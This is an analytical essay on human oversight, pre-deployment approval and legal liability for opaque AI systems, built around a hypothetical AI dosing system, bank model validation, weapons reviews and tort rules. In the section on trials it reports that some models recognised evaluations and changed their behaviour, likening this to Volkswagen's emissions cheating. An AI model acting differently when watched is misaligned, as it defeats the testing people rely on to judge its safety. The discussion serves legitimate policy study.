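The law gives human overseers some protection from blame. Negligence doesn't require a doctor to do the impossible, and fines under the AI Act fall on developers and deployers, not on the employees they appoint as overseers. In mock-jury studies, people rated a doctor who accepted an unusual dose recommended by an AI about as favourably as one who rejected it. But being sued is costly even for doctors who win, and employers and newspapers can blame people who weren't legally negligent.

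Sometimes the overseer also deserves some of the blame. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The case partly fits Elish's point, because prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. But the driver's job, unlike the doctor's, was to notice something that people can see, and the driver had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers alert.

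Nominal oversight does more damage when it also removes another protection. If a court accepts a token reviewer, the person affected loses the protection of Article 22. If the FDA wrongly accepts that doctors can review software, nobody has to show the agency that the software works. The AI Act is less exposed to this problem because its duties on accuracy, data quality and risk management are separate from oversight and still apply when the overseer is weak.

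Green would require an agency to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works before it uses an algorithm, and to submit that evidence for public review. The hospital could get this evidence from its tests with planted errors. The requirement is reasonable for any deployer, but if the tests show that doctors can't improve on the system, Green's approach gives the hospital no reason to keep them checking individual doses.

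### Watching for patterns and setting limits

Overseers can be useful without judging individual answers. A hospital pharmacist who can't tell whether a particular unusual dose is right may still notice that the system has started to recommend unusual doses too often.

Suppose the system makes 200 recommendations a week, and normally 5 percent of them, or ten, are unusual doses. The pharmacist can count these without reading the system's reasoning, and investigates whenever there are 20 or more in a week. If nothing is wrong, chance alone would produce that many about once in seven years. If a faulty update tripled the rate to 15 percent, the pharmacist would have about a 98 percent chance of noticing in the first week.

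Stopping the system also leads to mistakes. Specialists get ten doses in 100 wrong, so a week without the system would mean about 20 mistakes instead of six. Catching a serious fault early is worth one unnecessary week-long stop every seven years. But the pharmacist shouldn't keep the system switched off over a mild suspicion, because unless its mistakes are unusually harmful, patients are better off with it until its error rate passes 10 percent. The hospital also needs enough specialists to take over. Article 14 calls for a system that can halt "in a safe state", and a ward is not in a safe state if nobody there has chosen a dose for five years.

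Limits are cheaper. The hospital could block any dose above the published maximum and send every patient with kidney disease to a specialist.

Article 14 fits this kind of oversight well, since it mentions monitoring the system, detecting anomalies and stopping it. Article 22 of the GDPR does not, because it concerns individual decisions about people, and a pharmacist who watches weekly totals takes no part in those. The main weakness of monitoring is that it does not protect a patient affected by one of the system's ordinary mistakes. The system makes about six of these a week when it works normally, and they set off no alarm.

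### Being accountable without redoing the work

Many people are accountable for work they couldn't do themselves. British ministers answer to Parliament for what their departments do, and a hospital's chief executive answers for its surgery. On this view, the doctor could be responsible for the dose without being able to reproduce the reasoning behind it.

That is persuasive if the responsibility covers things the doctor controls. The doctor can check that the system used the right patient's records, that the weight and blood results are current, and that the system doesn't do badly for patients like this one. The doctor can also tell the patient that the dose is unusual and came from an AI system, watch closely for side effects, and report what happens. Failing to do any of these could fairly count against the doctor, and none of them takes a week.

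The comparison with ministers and executives fails because they can change budgets, staff and procedures, while a doctor on a ward usually can't choose the system or get more time. Article 26 addresses this by requiring hospitals to give overseers authority and support, but overseers may have formal authority that they can't use in practice. If a hospital made doctors write a page to justify each override but nothing when they accepted the system's output, doctors would learn to accept it. The hospital would then have shaped decisions that it later attributed to the doctors.

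The doctor shouldn't be held responsible for a mistake that nobody could have caught in the hour available. Responsibility should fall on the hospital that chose the system and the developer that built it, since both had months to test it.

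## Approving a system before it is used

Some laws call for a system to be examined before anyone relies on it, as drug regulators examine new medicines. Unlike an overseer, who judges one decision at a time, a person who approves a whole system has to predict its behaviour from its design, its test results or both.

### Challenging a bank's models

American banks use statistical models to set loan terms, detect fraud and estimate possible losses. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on managing the risk that such models are wrong. Its main idea was "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve's cover letter defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. The letter said this depends on incentives,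 competence and influence. Even a highly skilled reviewer has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on the model's launch, and lacks influence if traders can ignore them.

In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model for a portfolio of credit derivatives, and the estimated risk fell by about half. The bank's investigation (2013) found that a spreadsheet had divided by the sum of two numbers when the modeller meant to use their average. Reviewers had not challenged the model enough. They approved it after limited back-testing, which means comparing a model's estimates with what later happened. The portfolio lost about $6 billion, though the model was only one of the causes. Someone could have found the mistake by reading the formula, if they understood it, or by comparing the estimates with the losses, even if they didn't.

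On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge almost unchanged. Reviewers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it.

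Validation, the process of checking that a model works as expected, has three parts:

- Conceptual soundness: reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and data, and the tests its developers ran.
- Outcomes analysis: they compare its outputs with what happened in the world.
- Ongoing monitoring: they watch whether it still performs as customers, products and markets change.

Checking conceptual soundness is the part of a review that has traditionally required understanding the model. A reviewer who sees that a mortgage model assumes house prices never fall across the whole country can object even if all the data so far fit that assumption. The agencies have now loosened this requirement, accepting that for some models it may be more practical to use interpretability measures or compare the model with others than to evaluate its theory. Reviewers can compare two models without understanding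 either, but models trained on similar data may share a mistake.

Outcomes analysis needs only a model's results, but it can take a long time to reveal a bad model. Many banks estimate a daily loss that they should exceed on only one trading day in 100. International capital rules have traditionally added no penalty if a bank exceeds it on four or fewer days out of 250. If losses exceed a model's estimate twice as often as they should, the bank still has about a 44 percent chance of avoiding a penalty.

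Monitoring also relies mainly on results, although somebody has to decide which changes in the world are worth watching.

### The AI that the guidance leaves out

SR 26-2 covers ordinary machine learning, such as a neural network that scores loan applications. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to choose suitable controls for them under their existing risk management. If a bank used generative AI to recommend an unusual loan with 60 pages of reasoning, the guidance on validation wouldn't apply, even though the system would be among the hardest models to review.

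In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future", covering banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as a plan in June, and it does not seem to have appeared by early December. The FDIC published a request for information in November, but according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, it concerns examinations of banks' information technology.

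The OCC has partly filled the gap by itself. On 4 November it gave its bank examiners a framework aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI. The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence", the US government's new name for AI. It imposes no requirements on banks. Examiners are to focus more on what could go wrong than on how sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts (OCC, 2026). Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors for rating a use of AI, including explainability and whether the bank can reverse the decision.

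This ranking seems sensible for payments, because a bank can often recover money sent by mistake. It is less reassuring where a mistake is permanent.

### Reviewing new weapons

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but carries out its own legal reviews. States review their own weapons and seldom publish the results, so outsiders can rarely tell how good the reviews are.

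A reviewer has to establish, among other things, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a specific military target. In May 1995 Milan Martić, who led the rebel Serbs in Croatia, had rockets fired at Zagreb, and at least seven people died. A UN tribunal found in 2007 that the rockets, which were unguided and fired from the limit of their range, could not hit specific targets. People understood how the rockets worked, but using them on a city was unlawful because nobody could predict closely enough where they would land. By the same reasoning, an opaque guidance system that reliably hit what the soldiers aimed at would pass this part of the review.

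The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants a stricter rule for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once switched on. In 2021 it called on states to rule out those whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". How many weapons this would ban depends on the meaning of "sufficiently". A strict reading could cover every weapon that recognises targets with a large neural network, because no one can fully explain why such a network identifies a shape as a tank. But the proposal concerns the weapon's effects, and the committee also proposed limits on the types of target, the area and the length of time. A weapon that can attack only military radars, in one stretch of open sea, for half an hour, has fairly predictable effects even if its software is opaque.

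*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, published by The Science Diplomat in November 2026, reports that governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to produce a text, and the governments did not decide whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Whatever the text says, someone will still have to show that a particular weapon is predictable enough, probably by testing it.

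### A model that is safe because it is limited

Outcomes analysis cannot be used to assess the risk of a catastrophe, because nobody can wait for one to happen. AI companies face this problem when they assess their most capable models. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in its models from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*.

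METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

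Limited capability is a good reason to approve a system that nobody understands. A model that cannot carry out a catastrophic attack is safe in that respect, whatever its dispositions. But this reason holds only while capability stays limited, so each new model needs a fresh assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November and drew on much more internal data, again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

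The October review met only part of the banking standard for effective challenge. The reviewers had expertise and worked for a separate organisation. But they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, they described their review as relatively lightweight, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not redact anything. METR also can't make the company change a model, which a bank's validators should be able to do.

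### Whether test results can replace understanding

The case for approving opaque systems on their results goes roughly like this:

1. An approver needs to know how often a system will fail in use, and how badly.
2. Enough trials can show this.
3. People can run trials and count failures without comprehending the system.
4. So an approver doesn't need to comprehend it.

Medicine provides good evidence for this, because plausible mechanisms have badly misled doctors. In the 1980s, many doctors gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived heart attacks, because such heartbeats were a known warning sign of sudden death. A large American trial then tested two of these drugs in patients whose irregular heartbeats they were known to suppress. Only the trial revealed that the drugs increased the risk of death. In its 1991 results, 63 of 755 patients taking them had died,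 compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo.

The mathematics of trials is simple when there are no failures. If a system fails with probability *p* each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a system fails in 1 of every 1,000 trials on average, the probability that it completes 3,000 trials without a failure is 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, or just under 5 percent. A system with a higher failure rate would very probably have failed at least once, so 3,000 trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence. As a rule of thumb, when there are no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is three divided by the number of trials. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

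Suppose the dosing developer tests its system on 3,000 past patients and finds no tenfold overdoses. At 200 recommendations a week, a hospital makes about 10,000 a year, so the result is still compatible with up to ten tenfold overdoses a year. Blocking any dose above the published maximum would cost far less than running enough trials to rule out such overdoses.

#### When use differs from the trials

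The calculation assumes that the system will face the same mix of cases in use as in the trials. If only 30 of the 3,000 patients had kidney disease, the trials support only an upper limit of about 10 percent on the rate of tenfold overdoses in such patients. A kidney clinic that relied on the overall figure could underestimate the rate by a factor of nearly 100.

The US Army's Patriot missile system had a similar problem in Iraq in 2003, when its batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three airmen. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the army had prepared Patriot for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one. A system that mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would probably make no such mistakes in an exercise with 300 flights, but about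 four in a war with 40,000.

People who design trials can't test every difference between the trials and the world, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they guess better if they know something about how the system works. This weakens the claim that trials need no comprehension. It is easier to see that kidney function matters to the dose of a drug than to know what will confuse a neural network. Small choices in the test can also affect the results. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's warning that scores can change with the order of the answer options.

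A system may also behave differently because it is in a trial. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and run cleanly during them. US regulators said in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Investigators could find the engineers responsible, but an AI model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) reports that some of Anthropic's models recognised evaluations and changed their behaviour, and that the company thinks they may do so more often than its researchers can detect. Running the same test another 3,000 times wouldn't help, but more realistic tests would, as would covertly watching the system in real use or learning enough about its internal workings to tell when it has noticed a test.

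#### Failures too rare to test for

Trials are best at finding errors that are fairly common. A trial quickly shows that a system gets three doses in 100 wrong, but the worst failures are often far rarer. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they kill people no more often than American drivers do. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

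Aviation regulators demand far more, expecting a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate that, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argued that for this reason testing cannot establish such reliability for software. Regulators rely instead on evidence of how engineers specified, wrote and reviewed the code, which resembles a bank's review of conceptual soundness. That evidence is largely missing for a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training. An approver can still limit what the system can do, as the Red Cross committee proposes for weapons, or keep it out of uses where a single failure would be a disaster.

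#### Systems that change after approval

An AI developer may release a new version every month, but the 3,000 trials tested the old one. Steptoe notes that, under the OCC's framework, validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or if updates, new prompts or other companies' changes alter its behaviour. A bank may not hear about a change. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* points out that software vendors often build on AI from another company, with which the bank has no contract.

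Collecting new results from live use is too slow. At 200 recommendations a week, the hospital needs 15 weeks to reach 3,000, by which time the developer could have replaced the system three times. Rerunning the old cases takes perhaps a day, but if developers keep adjusting the system until it passes the same 3,000 cases, a perfect score gradually stops being evidence that it will work for new patients. Testers therefore have to keep some cases secret and replace them regularly.

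A regulator can also approve the procedure for making changes. Since 2022, American law has let a medical device maker submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, changes within it need no new approval. The hospital could similarly test an update by running both versions on the same patients and examining only the answers that differ. If the new version changed the dose for 60 of 3,000 patients, specialists would have to check the reasoning behind 60 answers. At a week each and $8,000 a week, that would cost $480,000. A large developer could afford this for a yearly update but might well refuse to pay it every month.

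## Liability that does not depend on understanding

Even if the dosing developer tests every update, the hospital sets sensible limits and the doctor uses the hour well, the system will get about three doses in 100 wrong. A patient injured by one of them has no claim in negligence, because nobody was careless. Some legal rules would still entitle that patient to compensation from whoever runs the activity, sells the product or owes the patient care.

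### Strict liability for the developer

The classic English case is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). A mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water burst through old shafts into a neighbour's coal mine. The owner had not been careless himself, but he had to pay because he had collected something on his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped. American courts apply a similar rule to blasting with explosives.

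Even this rule depends partly on foresight. In *Cambridge Water* (1994), the House of Lords held that a tannery was not liable for solvent that had seeped into a borehole, because nobody at the time could have foreseen that kind of damage. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which American courts often follow. The latest one on this subject limits strict liability to activities that are not in common use and that carry a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. A dosing system that injures fewer patients than specialists do would be very unlikely to meet that test, though a legislature could still make its developer strictly liable.

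Suppose hospitals use the system 10,000 times a year and it recommends the expected 300 wrong doses. If one wrong dose in ten injures the patient, at an average cost of $500,000, the developer would owe 30 patients a total of $15 million a year. It could add $1,500 to the price of each recommendation, so that everyone who benefits from the system shares the cost of the injuries. The developer would also want to find out where the system does badly. In the hospital records used earlier, at least half of the wrong doses were for patients with kidney disease. A developer that stopped offering the system for those patients would save at least $7.5 million a year in damages.

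A strict liability law would probably make the developer pay only for wrong doses, because strong drugs injure some patients even at the right dose. The family would still have the difficult task of proving, as in negligence, that the dose was wrong and that another dose would have prevented the injury.

Weil also argues for strict liability on the ground that, under negligence law, courts cannot question a developer's decision to release an AI system at all if no known precaution would have made it safer. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) illustrates the argument with a truck driver who takes a longer route because it is prettier. The extra miles put pedestrians at risk, but hardly any judge would let a jury call the choice negligent. A strictly liable driver would take the longer route only if it was worth the added danger.

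Ramakrishnan disagrees, because courts can find that going ahead was itself careless. In an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if cricket can't be played on a ground without substantial risk, nobody should play it there. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer sued over a model's dangerous behaviour had argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions. Since 2026, California has barred defendants from pleading that an AI system acted autonomously, although they can still dispute foreseeability.

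### Paying for harm that nobody can predict

Bathaee rejects a general rule of strict liability for AI, arguing that it makes sense only if a program's creator can anticipate the harm and adjust the program, or can at least predict the harm well enough to insure against it. Ordinary manufacturers know how often their products injure people, but the makers of black-box AI may not.

The dosing developer can budget for injuries without knowing which patients will be injured. If the true average is 30 injuries a year, random variation would usually leave the yearly total between about 20 and 41, costing between $10 million and about $20 million. An insurer could cover that without knowing anything about neural networks. The developer can also take precautions that depend only on the rate of harm, such as raising the price, excluding a group of patients or selling less.

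The objection is stronger in the first year. Because the system has a short record, the true number of mistakes could be anywhere from about 100 to 900, and claims could total between $5 million and $45 million. An insurer might charge for the worst case or refuse. Bathaee expects large companies to take such a risk and new ones to stay away, which seems right, though a new company could start small. With 500 patients, even the highest error rate would produce only about 45 mistakes and about $2 million in claims, and the developer would learn a lot from them. Bathaee would accept strict liability in the most dangerous settings. This seems to conflict with the objection, since those settings often have the least data.

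Ramakrishnan makes a better objection, that developers would pay for all the harm their systems do but earn only part of the benefit. Suppose specialists making the same 10,000 decisions would make 1,000 mistakes and injure 100 patients, with 20 of those injuries caused by carelessness. Under negligence law, the hospital would pay $10 million for those 20 injuries. If the developer added its $15 million liability to the system's price, the hospital would save $5 million by keeping the specialists, but 70 more patients would be injured each year than with the system.

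Weil answers that governments should subsidise AI whose benefits go largely to other people. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change how a developer trains a model to answer particular questions. The developer of the dosing system could still cut its bill by making the system decline every case in which it would depart from the usual dose. In the earlier records, the hospital would then lose 90 correct answers that specialists had missed and avoid only 20 mistakes. A neater solution would be to make the hospital strictly liable for its specialists' mistakes as well. It would then pay $50 million without the system and $15 million with it. But that would change malpractice law for every doctor who prescribes the drug.

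### Harms too large to pay for

Strict liability gives developers much weaker incentives when a disaster would bankrupt them. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a model that could cause $200 billion in damage. Without precautions, the chance of this is 2 percent. Adding what the developer could actually be made to pay gives:

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected payment by developer | Developer's total | Expected damage to everyone |
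|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million | $200 million |

A developer that cared only about money would choose the basic precautions, although the comprehensive ones would be far better for everyone else. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law does better because a careful developer has a chance of owing nothing. On these figures, it helps if courts treat the advanced precautions as reasonable care, because the developer would then spend $50 million on them and save $10 million overall. But if courts demanded the comprehensive precautions, the developer would still choose the basic ones, which would cost it $60 million rather than $200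 million. If liability is limited to what the company owns, no rule would make it worth the company's money to spend $200 million to avoid a risk that costs it at most $100 million.

Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages, which are sums on top of compensation. When a system causes a small harm that shows it could also have caused a disaster, the court would add a share of the damage that the developer could never pay for. The extra sum would be

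(*H* − *A*) × *p* / *q*,

where *H* is the damage from the disaster, *A* is what the developer could pay, *p* is the chance of the disaster and *q* is the chance of the smaller incident. In the example, $195 billion is out of reach. If small incidents are 100 times as likely as the disaster, each would cost the developer an extra $1.95 billion. It would then have good reason to prevent both, or to buy insurance, which Weil would make compulsory for the most dangerous models.

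Of these proposals, only this one makes a developer pay for a disaster before it happens. Its weak point is *p*, because courts would have to estimate the chance of something that has never occurred. If the disaster were a tenth as likely as they thought, the right sum would be $195 million. American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be acceptable, so an incident that did $1 million of damage could seldom cost the developer more than $10 million in total. Judges also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a limit that Weil would remove.

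None of this would change the result in the dosing case, because a wrong dose harms one patient at a time and the developer can insure against that.

### Treating the system like an employee

An employer is normally liable when an employee negligently injures someone while doing their job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. For example, a bus company is liable if its driver carelessly hits a cyclist. Several scholars want to extend this rule, called vicarious liability, so that a company would be liable for harm caused by an AI system if a person who acted the same way would be negligent.

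The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks English law doesn't allow a company to be held vicariously liable for what an AI system does. As Mishcon de Reya explains, a company can be vicariously liable only for a wrong committed by another legal person, and an AI system isn't one. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses AI.

After consulting on a draft, the Taskforce added a section on non-delegable duties, such as those a hospital owes its patients and an employer owes its staff. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The Supreme Court held that the council could be liable for the contractor's carelessness because the school had taken responsibility for her care. The same principle explains the earlier example of the NHS trust and its faulty diagnostic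 tool.

This suits the family well if the developer was careless. They could sue the hospital, which they know and which can pay, and leave it to recover the money from the developer. A&O Shearman notes that the trust would have to seek a contribution from the developer. The Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 allows such claims only against someone who is also liable for the same damage.

The hospital's liability is less clear if the developer was careful and the dose was simply one of the three in 100. The duty in *Woodland* was to make sure that reasonable care was taken, and here everyone took it. Mishcon de Reya summarises the Taskforce as saying that the hospital is likely to be liable even if it wasn't negligent in allowing the use of AI, which leaves open whether somebody else must have been negligent. If the hospital is liable even when nobody was negligent, it would bear the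 whole loss unless its contract with the developer said otherwise, because a careful developer would not be liable to contribute.

One of Ramakrishnan's objections to employer-style liability for AI is that it would sometimes depend on how the developer happened to build the system. Suppose a chatbot says that a poisonous mushroom is edible because its developer connected it to a bad database. Relying on the database was reasonable, so a court that treated the chatbot like an employee might find no negligence, although the developer's mistake caused the poisoning. Another objection is that the rule wouldn't work well for a model that anyone can download, since the model no longer acts on the developer's behalf.

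Negligence is also hard to define for an AI system. A court could compare the system's error rate with that of competent professionals, but this stops working once they all use the system, because its error rate can then never be higher than theirs. In the dosing case, the comparison would already favour the system. If the patient had kidney disease, the family would do better to compare results for patients with that condition. A court could instead review the 60 pages as it would a doctor's notes, but they may not show how the system actually reached its decision, and an expert would need a week to check them.

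### Treating the system as a product

The new EU directive makes developers liable for harm from defective software without proof of fault, but whether software counts as a product is less clear elsewhere. Whittaker reports that software by itself is unlikely to count as "goods" under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, which the Law Commission plans to review. In the United States, a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). The case concerned a teenager's suicide, and the parties later settled. No American state court has clearly resolved whether software in general is a product.

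Ramakrishnan accepts that product liability may be worth extending to AI, but only alongside negligence, mainly because it is limited to products sold or distributed commercially. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July were still in testing at OpenAI, so a product liability claim over that attack would probably fail. A claim would also fail if the model had been stolen from a developer that guarded it badly.

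Product liability cases also focus on the finished product. Under California's standard instructions, jurors weigh its risks against the cost and drawbacks of a safer design. That test suits a ladder, but developers don't design the numbers inside a neural network, and the complaint may be that they tested it too little or didn't monitor how people used it. Some courts also ask whether the product was as safe as its buyers would expect, which can leave other victims unprotected. After the Oklahoma City bombing, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against a company whose fertiliser had allegedly gone into the bomb, partly because the victims couldn't show that it was less safe than a farmer would expect.

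These objections are strong for companies that build general-purpose models, but they matter much less for the dosing developer, which sold its system to hospitals for one purpose. The family could point to a safer design without explaining the network, since the same system could have a limit that sends patients with kidney disease to a specialist. They would still have to persuade a court that a system better than specialists on average was defective.

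The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 by the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would settle whether AI systems are products. It would let injured people sue developers in federal court under rules drawn from product liability. A hospital that used a system would generally become liable as a developer only if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. Neither chamber seems to have voted on the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it is enacted first. Durbin is leaving the Senate then, so another senator would have to replace him as a sponsor if the bill were reintroduced.

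In October 2024, the ALI began its own project on civil liability for AI, led by Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University. It is writing principles, which recommend rules to courts and legislatures but bind neither. No final text seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and ALI projects often take many years.

### Making negligence easier to prove

Ramakrishnan would mostly keep negligence but change it in two ways. The first would apply the reasoning of the falling flour barrel case to AI, so that a jury could find a developer negligent solely because its model clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide. The second, stronger change would make the developer prove that it had been careful.

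The other would widen the range of harms that developers must take care to avoid. If a carelessly tested AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer usually can't sue the developer in negligence, because negligence law seldom covers purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan would give developers a duty to avoid releasing agents that do things that would be frauds or other deliberate wrongs if a person did them. The court wouldn't have to find that either the company or the machine intended the wrong. Like Abungu's broad duty of care, this would leave juries to decide whether the developer had been careful enough.

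The malfunction rule works when an ordinary person can see that the answer was terrible. Ramakrishnan distinguishes a medical chatbot that invents plainly false information from one that suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, and would not hold the developer automatically liable for the second. An unusual dose backed by 60 pages of expert-level reasoning is much closer to the second. As a system's reasoning improves, fewer of its mistakes will look like malfunctions, so the rule will help fewer of the people the system injures.

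### Who pays in the dosing case

A country can also pay injured people directly. New Zealand has done so since 1974 through a public scheme that covers accidental injuries, including many caused by medical treatment. People generally can't sue for compensation for an injury the scheme covers. A family there would not have to find out who was at fault, but the developer would not pay for its mistakes unless the scheme charged it according to its injury record.

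Assuming that the dose was wrong and injured the patient, the rules would work out roughly like this:

| Rule | Everyone was careful | The developer skipped tests it should have run |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The family bears the loss. | The developer pays if the family can show that the tests would have prevented the injury. |
| Strict liability | The developer pays. | The developer pays. |
| Non-delegable duty in England | Unclear, but possibly the hospital pays. | The hospital pays if the lack of tests caused the injury, and can recover from the developer. |
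| Employer-style liability | The hospital or developer pays if the system did worse than a competent specialist should. | The same. |
| Product liability | The developer pays if a court finds a defect. | The same, and the missing tests may help to show a defect. |
| Public scheme | The public pays. | The public pays. |

Strict liability and a public scheme are clearly best for a family that mainly needs money for care, but money isn't all that injured people want. In 1994 Charles Vincent, Magi Young and Angela Phillips published a survey of 227 British patients and relatives who were taking legal action over medical treatment. Many wanted an explanation, or wanted to stop the same thing happening to others.

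A developer that pays claims automatically doesn't have to explain anything, and the payment doesn't mean anyone did wrong. Ramakrishnan notes that negligence claims give lawyers a reason to search a company's files and publish what they find. In a lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had used ChatGPT, his family alleged that OpenAI had rushed out a model over its safety staff's objections. A developer that paid every claim promptly might never face such allegations.

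Legislators could make the duty to explain separate from the duty to pay. Since 2014, NHS trusts in England have had a duty to tell patients about serious safety incidents, apologise and give a truthful account of what they know. In the dosing case, the trust could tell the family that the dose came from an AI system, how often such doses had been wrong, and whether the trust had known of a problem with similar patients. It couldn't say why the system chose the dose, but it could answer much of what the family would want to know.

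Damages cannot bring back a patient who has died or make up for a disaster that kills thousands. Ramakrishnan adds that the prospect of paying them can discourage developers from looking for dangers, as Rane also argued, and that a company that already owes more than it can pay may take greater risks in the hope of earning its way out. Legislatures could make developers pay extra damages if they had not employed independent investigators, but Ramakrishnan doubts that this would be enough and wants outside experts or officials to check the most capable models before they do harm. In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued that such regulation might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged, but the 2026 article says they are now emerging.
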